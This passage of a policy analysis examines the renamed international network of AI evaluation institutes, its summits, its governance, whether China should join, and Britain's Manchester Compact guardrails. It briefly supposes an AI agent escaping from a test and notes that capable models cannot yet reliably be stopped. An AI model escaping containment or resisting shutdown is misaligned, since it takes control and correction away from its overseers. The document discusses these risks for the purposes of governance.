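One reading of the name change is that the members were retreating from safety. MLex's headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, presents it as one of several such changes, and the British and American bodies had already dropped the word that year. Others saw the new name as a more precise description of technical work. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from the civil society project CADE, describes a move away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks" and towards comparable evaluation of capabilities and risks. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*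 calls the older idea of AI safety "sometimes ambiguous". BABL AI has a commercial interest in measurement because it audits AI systems, but the criticism is fair, since people have used "AI safety" for everything from biased hiring software to human extinction.

Another possible reason for the new name is that it kept the United States in the network. No member has given this as the reason, but it fits what American officials wrote afterwards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) cites the commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan to justify the US centre's participation. It says the centre takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Defending a network of "safety institutes" on those grounds would have been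 awkward, because the same administration had just removed that label from its own centre. NIST also uses the centre's new name when crediting it with founding the network in November 2024, although the centre was not yet called that.

The two readings are compatible, because the members may have dropped the word to keep the Americans in the network. Their public texts show how far the change went.

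| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Renaming notice, December 2025 | Posts of February and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | "advance AI safety" | Measure "the capabilities of advanced AI" | Strengthen "the science that underpins AI evaluation" |
| Risk | Understand the risks and "minimize harm" | No mention | How tests should reflect real harm; which dangerous details to withhold |
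| Benefit of cooperation | Fewer global risks; wider access to AI | Public trust, adoption, jobs | Trust and "confident adoption" |
| Countries outside | Share information and tools with "all regions of the world" | No mention | No specific plan |

The word "safety" occurs 15 times in the body of the mission statement, but in the December notice it appears only in the network's old name, and "risk" does not appear. The notice, written by British officials, puts more weight on adoption. In it, Narayan, the AI minister, called trust in AI "a necessity", and the notice linked that trust to new jobs and opportunities for businesses.

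Measuring a capability is still useful for safety, because a score for hacking ability can warn a government about a model. The same score can also help a company sell the model. The mission statement committed members to testing for safety, while the later texts let whoever commissions a test decide its purpose. The 2026 posts discuss risk again, but mostly as a question of method.

It is harder to show that the network has scaled back its safety work. Its last joint exercise took place five months before the renaming, so the lack of one since is weak evidence of a retreat. The new name made it easier for members to avoid the subject of danger, but it doesn't prevent them from studying it.

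### New Delhi, Seoul and the road to Geneva

In February 2026 the institutes met during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to UK AISI, they had planned to compare lessons, try their approaches against real uses of AI and agree priorities for the next phase. They do not appear to have published what they agreed.

The political leaders' most concrete decision was where to hold the next summits. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates is to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

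In July the institutes met again, in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their San Diego meeting was also held alongside a research conference, which is sensible because many of the people they need are already in town. Companies and civil society groups joined them, and the members showed each other their evaluation tools and discussed the difficulty of testing agents. The AI Security Institute announced that the members had completed their first best-practice document, the clearest product of any of these meetings so far.

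The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, names Fabiola Gianotti as the Swiss government's delegate. She has experience keeping many governments working on one scientific project, having run CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025. Her job includes prompting "potential initiatives and outcomes", but the Swiss have not yet announced any.

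In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider promises that Switzerland will build on the four earlier summits and try to bring together the existing forums, including those of the UN and the OECD. Schneider also wants to help communities with fewer resources find their way among these forums, which would help a member like Kenya that cannot send experts to all of them. The organisers will hold preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, so an institute could put forward a technical proposal before the leaders arrive.

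### How the network works

The network has no published charter. Its rules have to be pieced together from the mission statement and a few notices.

| Matter | What the members have published | What remains undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A list of ten | How to apply, who approves, how a member leaves |
| Leadership | Britain as coordinator "in 2026" | How members chose it, its exact powers, who comes next |
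| Work | Four areas in 2024; evaluation practice since December 2025 | A current work plan with deadlines |
| Funding | Nothing | Any common budget or contributions |
| Staff | Nothing | Whether a secretariat exists |
| Decisions | Points of "consensus" and open questions | Any voting rule or veto |
| Duties | Things that members "intend" or "plan" to do | – |

Signing the Seoul Statement did not determine membership in the network. Germany and Italy signed but are not members, and Kenya is a member although it did not sign. Germany's planned institute could become the first real test of how the network admits members. Germany has a strong claim to join as a Seoul signatory, but the network has no public admission procedure.

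The coordinator's role seems closer to editing than directing. The British government said it would be "helping shape" the members' efforts, and the UK institute promised to turn their discussions into detailed guidance. The institute described the role as lasting for 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the members have not announced whether Britain will continue or someone else will take over.

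In practice, members seem to decide by consensus. In February 2026 they published the points on which they all agreed and listed the rest as open questions. Consensus lets a government join without giving up control, but it probably also lets one reluctant member delay a common rule.

Each member presumably pays for its own staff, travel and tests, which keeps the network cheap to run and gives more influence to institutes that can afford to run models for everyone else. Members have divided some of the work by subject. Canada, for example, wrote the research agenda on AI-generated content. There is no public list of each member's current responsibilities.

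None of the texts creates a binding duty. A member can skip a test, keep a result secret or ignore the guidance, and the others can only try to persuade it. No commitment in the network prevented the White House from interrupting British access to American models in September 2026. The lack of binding duties also let the institutes start quickly, since no parliament had to ratify anything, and let a new American government stay in the network without accepting obligations that its predecessor had negotiated.

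### Whether China should belong

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. China is already in the G20, but the argument also applies to the network, because a common method for testing frontier models is incomplete if the developers of many leading open-weight models take no part in it.

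People in member countries can download those models, so their governments have a direct interest in how Chinese developers test them. The institutes can test a released model without China's help, as the British and American teams have done, but they cannot easily find out what went wrong during its training or what its developer's own tests found. Chinese membership might help them get such information. China's signature in Paris is a small point in favour of membership because it shows that Beijing will sign an international text on AI, although a general declaration commits a government to very little.

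The American objection to admitting China is political as well as technical. NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among its reasons for being in the network, and the US centre's remit includes searching adversaries' systems for back doors. Admitting China could drive the United States out, and the members would then have traded the country with the most capable closed models for one whose best models they can mostly download already.

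Another objection is that detailed results on hacking or biological weapons, which Canada's institute advises evaluators not to publish, could help a hostile government. China also has no obvious candidate for the seat, since its safety association represents laboratories and does not test models for the state.

The security objection to admitting China is a good reason to limit membership if members share confidential findings about dangerous abilities. Since December 2025, however, their known work has mostly been advice on choosing benchmarks and keeping records, which they publish for anyone to read, so there is little in it to protect. The change of name may have kept the United States in the network, but it has also weakened secrecy as a reason to exclude China.

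Full membership for China is unrealistic while the US centre has its present instructions. The network could instead invite Chinese scientists to the workshops that companies and civil society groups already attend, and keep confidential tests among members. Incident reporting would be a good first subject, because a laboratory can warn others that an agent escaped from a test without sharing the model or the test questions.

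### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Eight of the network's ten members belong to it. Singapore does not, and Kenya takes part only through the African Union. China, India, Germany and Italy are also G20 members.

In his September speech to the UN, Burnham put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed common standards to give governments the transparency and access they needed to prepare for the risks, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish news report. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) described these as the kind of global rules that Trump rejects. In the same speech, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and defence, so the two governments can cooperate on security despite disagreeing about rules.

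On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", after the city that will host the summit, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports. The Prime Minister's Office published four guardrails for governments to agree on:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
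3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would change most for developers, who now decide much of what outsiders can see. They are also the two the institutes can help with, because checking a company's claims requires agreed tests. The first is harder to turn into a rule. Almost everybody wants to be able to stop a system that goes wrong, but researchers cannot yet reliably guarantee this for the most capable models.

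Burnham presented the four principles as the start of a conversation, and told MPs he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump so that everyone would be "talking the same language". In the exchange he published, Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had become worried themselves and thought intervention was needed. His answer is useful support for guardrails in general, but it does not promise that such evidence will be disclosed.

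At home, Burnham is setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although many in Parliament want stronger oversight sooner. Seeking international agreement first makes sense if the G20 moves quickly, but if it does not, a government that opposes the Compact could also delay British law.

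Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline means "coalition of the willing", and Britain may well have to settle for one. A text signed only by willing governments could still be useful if they included those of the countries where the leading developers are based. Without the United States, it would miss most of the companies Burnham has been telephoning.

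### Four tests for a summit promise

A reader can judge a promise by asking who is responsible for it, when it is due, who will pay and what outsiders will be able to read afterwards. The responsible party should be a person or body that can do the work, since no one can hold "the participants" to a promise. The money should be for the promised work. Switzerland secured funding for the Geneva summit early, as the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of organising it at nearly 6 million francs. That money pays for the meeting, and whatever leaders promise there will need its own budget. The published result should also be more than an announcement of the next meeting.

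The table shows the tests applied to the Seoul summit's promise of a network, the UK institute's promise of guidance shortly before the New Delhi summit, and the plan for Manchester.

| Test | A network (May 2024) | Best-practice guidance (February 2026) | Manchester Compact (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | No | Yes, Britain as coordinator | Yes, the British government |
| Date | No | Yes, later in 2026 | Partly, during the 2027 presidency |
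| Money | No | None announced | British funds for testing and standards; none for the Compact itself |
| Published result | Yes, mission statement in November 2024 | Yes, guidance in July 2026 | None yet |

The Seoul promise failed the first three tests, but the network still appeared within six months. The promise was easy to keep because several institutes already existed and a forum needed no new law or common budget. The tests therefore poorly predict whether governments will do something easy that they already want to do. They are more useful for showing who is to blame if nothing happens, and nobody could have been blamed if the network had not appeared after Seoul.

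The guidance did best because the member responsible for it had the staff to write much of it and needed the other members only to agree on voluntary advice. Burnham has a much harder task. He can lead work on the Compact, but he cannot deliver it without the consent of governments that disagree about whether global rules should exist.

The UK institute has also made a smaller promise with an earlier deadline. It is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. It had not done so by 6 December, but it can do so without anyone else's consent. The document will be most useful if it specifies what a developer must disclose, to whom, and how soon after an incident. Governments could then accept or reject specific requirements, which they cannot do with four principles that nearly everyone can endorse.
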